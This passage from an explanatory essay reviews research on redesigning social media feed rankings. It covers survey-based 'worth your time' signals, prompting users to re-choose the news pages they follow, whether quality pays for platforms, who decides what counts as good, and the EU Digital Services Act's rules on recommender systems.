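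The ranking that added news was one of two that clearly reduced hostility on their own. But it didn't measurably improve what people knew about the news, which was its purpose. People who got it also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.068 standard deviations), perhaps because news is often grim or because it pushed out posts they liked. The ranking that favoured constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by about as much without clearly worsening people's experiences. On this evidence, a platform could do more for its users by being stricter about tone than by adding news.

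### Asking whether a post was worth it

A platform can also keep its ranking method but predict something better than clicks. Many platforms already ask a small random sample of users about individual posts, for example "Is this post worth your time?" They then train a model to predict how every user would answer about every post, and add that prediction to the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop did this.

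Random sampling gives these surveys an advantage over likes, which come mostly from a small number of very active people, some of whom have ulterior motives. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. A survey is much harder to manipulate if users can't choose when they get it.

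The predictions are weak, though. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. In the earlier example of choosing 100 items out of 1,000, a guide with a correlation of 0.2 achieves an average value of 0.35, compared with a best possible average of 1.75. That assumes people's answers measure value perfectly, which they don't. Clicks would do better if their correlation with value were 0.3. But if clicks have a correlation of −0.2 with value in politics, even a weak survey model is a large improvement there.

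Platforms seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

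The wording of a survey question matters a great deal. Workshop participants said that nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it. These are different meanings of value, and a platform chooses which one to measure when it writes the question.

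Asking people what they want doesn't always produce a kinder feed. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's posts by whether the user said they wanted to see similar posts. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, this problem largely went away. They had only about twenty posts per user, half of them chosen for engagement, whereas a platform could search thousands for civil posts from political opponents.

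### Asking people to choose again

In the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (*Frictions in News Consumption*, 2026) asked people to reconsider the news pages they followed, which are a more lasting part of a feed than a single post. These pages didn't match the ones people said they wanted. The researchers recruited more than 3,000 Americans in early 2025. Most had never deliberately chosen their pages. They had followed a page when a friend or Facebook suggested it, and kept following it.

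The researchers then showed some participants a menu of popular news pages, with buttons to follow or unfollow each one. They gave others personalised information about how reliable various outlets were, but no menu, and a third group got both. (A fourth got the menu with information about political slant.)

| What participants got | News pages added | Effect on reliability of pages followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
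| Reliability information only | 0.09 | None detected |
| Menu only | 1.90 | Small, not significant |
| Both | 2.00 | +0.21 standard deviations |

Of those who got only the menu, 71% changed at least one of the pages they followed, although nobody paid or encouraged them to. All the groups with a menu ended up following a less one-sided set of pages, mainly because they added outlets from the other side. Four weeks later they had dropped only 5% of the new pages. Following a page more than doubled the chance that someone visited the outlet's website in the next month.

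People might have chosen respectable outlets to please the researchers. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues gave up their access to the list of pages that one more group followed, told the group they had done so, and asked for access again at the end. That group had made similar choices.

This is the most encouraging of the platform experiments, because it moved people towards what they had said they wanted without requiring anyone to score posts. But it still involved editorial judgment, since the researchers chose which outlets to put on the menu and left out those they considered purveyors of misinformation. Only 6.3% of the people who got the menu alone added an outlet that wasn't on it. In practice, whoever writes the menu decides most of what people will consider, as an editor does when picking a shortlist.

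Prompting users seems to matter more than giving them an option. Platforms have offered settings for years, but Cunningham and colleagues report that no more than a few percent of users adjust most of them. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept it when it was on by default.

Giving users control can also have unexpected side effects. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from an invented platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose to use it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had no choice. Measuring only satisfaction would have made the filter look successful and missed the difference in perceived hostility.

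### Does quality pay for itself?

Platforms have a financial reason to resist some of these changes. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others hid toxic posts from some users. Time on Facebook fell by about a tenth, and people spent part of the time they saved on sites where the posts were still visible. The researchers also ran a survey experiment, and concluded that toxic posts can raise engagement while making users worse off. If only one company hid toxic posts, it would lose some of its audience to competitors.

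Milder changes had much smaller effects on time spent. The five election rankings reduced active time by an average of 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and increased it by 19 on X. If X's ranking already maximised active time, any change should have reduced it, so there was evidently some room to make X less hostile without losing people's attention. More time on X isn't necessarily good for users, though, and the experiment didn't measure advertising revenue.

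The main reason to expect quality to benefit a platform is that people who are glad they visited come back. Short tests are bad at detecting this. Suppose a new ranking immediately reduces activity by 0.4% but also reduces the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 1.95%. Activity will be lower than under the old ranking for about eight months, but 0.8% higher after two years. A two-week test, which is typical before a launch, will detect only the loss.

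Cunningham and colleagues collected two cases that fit this pattern. Facebook randomly removed some quality terms from certain users' rankings, mainly the penalties for clickbait and for sites stuffed with advertisements. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group.

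Both cases concern material that people tend to regret quickly, such as a headline that a reader recognizes as misleading within seconds of clicking. There is less reason to think that removing toxic posts will bring users back more often, because someone who has enjoyed an hour of insulting the other political party may not regret it at all. The evidence may also be skewed, because it comes from leaked documents and from what companies have chosen to publish, and companies seldom publicize quality measures that lost them users.

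Better recommendations may benefit users in ways that activity metrics don't measure. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but those who got the second kind felt better off and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A subscription business could profit from that, while an advertising business would get fewer clicks now and have to trust that users would return.

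Even where quality does pay, it pays only for improvements that users notice, which leaves out most civic benefit.

### Who decides what counts as good

Even if all these methods worked, many people would object to a handful of companies deciding what billions of users ought to see. A newspaper reader who dislikes the editor's taste can buy a different newspaper, but someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people on it. A definition of quality can also favour one political side. Epstein and colleagues found that X amplified posts expressing tradition and conformity to rules and demoted those about caring and protecting nature. An engineer who reversed this pattern would be making a political decision.

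One answer is that platforms already influence politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people more active and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. Choosing to leave the ranking alone therefore has political effects too.

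This answer refutes the idea that engagement ranking is neutral, but it doesn't justify a company pursuing whatever effects it likes. An unplanned side effect is different from an attempt to change people's minds, and some of the election rankings were designed to change how users felt about their opponents. The participants in that experiment had consented, but ordinary users of a redesigned feed would not have.

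Letting users choose the ranking avoids some of this. The researchers who found the misalignment on X have built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the values a user selects. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), they first tested whether people could tell such a feed from the ordinary one. But they acknowledge that the extension could echo personal tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). And because so few people change their settings, the company's default will still decide what most users see.

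Surveys give more of the public a say, but they can disguise an editorial decision instead of replacing it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question whose answers justify demoting what it already wanted to demote. Outsiders can't detect this if the platform publishes only the question it chose. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

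A third approach is to promote posts that people who usually disagree all approve of. X does this with community notes, the corrections that users write under misleading posts. It favours notes that get support from both sides of whatever divides the raters. In 2022 the company's researchers found that readers rated such notes more helpful, and that the notes were better at correcting false beliefs. The platform sets a procedure and leaves the verdict to its users, which seems easier to defend than a score for quality.

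A rule that requires approval from both parties can rank accurate news low. If the hospital story embarrasses the governing party, that party's supporters may dislike it however accurate it is. The election ranking that looked for approval from both parties also used a language model's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, without consulting any of them. It did not clearly reduce hostility, and it was the only one of the five rankings that reduced time on X.

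Edelman and colleagues argue that all of these methods require value judgments, because somebody has to decide which choices reflect what a person cares about and which reflect compulsion or pressure. They want systems to represent people's values and the reasons behind them explicitly, without favouring one idea of a good life, but they admit that this is still mostly theory. For now, a platform can at least state its criteria, as Swedish Radio does with its ratings, so that people can argue with them.

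### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, makes some of these practices legal duties. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data. Every year they must assess the risks their systems create, including risks to civic discourse, media pluralism and mental wellbeing, and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the ranking.

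Explaining the parameters is useful but incomplete, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish the exact weights. In the earlier example, the hospital story, the pensions report and the transfer rumour each came first at some weight, and a company could have described any of those rankings as "a balance of interest and importance".

The option without profiling protects people who don't want a company to study their behaviour, but it may not give them a better feed. Many platforms provide a chronological list, and when researchers gave Facebook users something close to one in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Facebook's normal ranking included quality terms as well as engagement, so switching it off removed both. Opting out also may not undo the algorithm's earlier effects. In the experiment on X, people who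 moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't move back politically, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the first exposure has persistent effects.

The duty to assess risks comes closest to an editor's responsibility for the whole page. Each company assesses its own risks first, and independent auditors and the European Commission can then challenge the assessment. But the duty concerns harm, so a platform could satisfy it with a feed that does little harm but also little good. The Act also requires platforms that offer several rankings to make the choice easy to find, but it doesn't require them to ask people to choose, which is what made the difference in the Facebook experiment.
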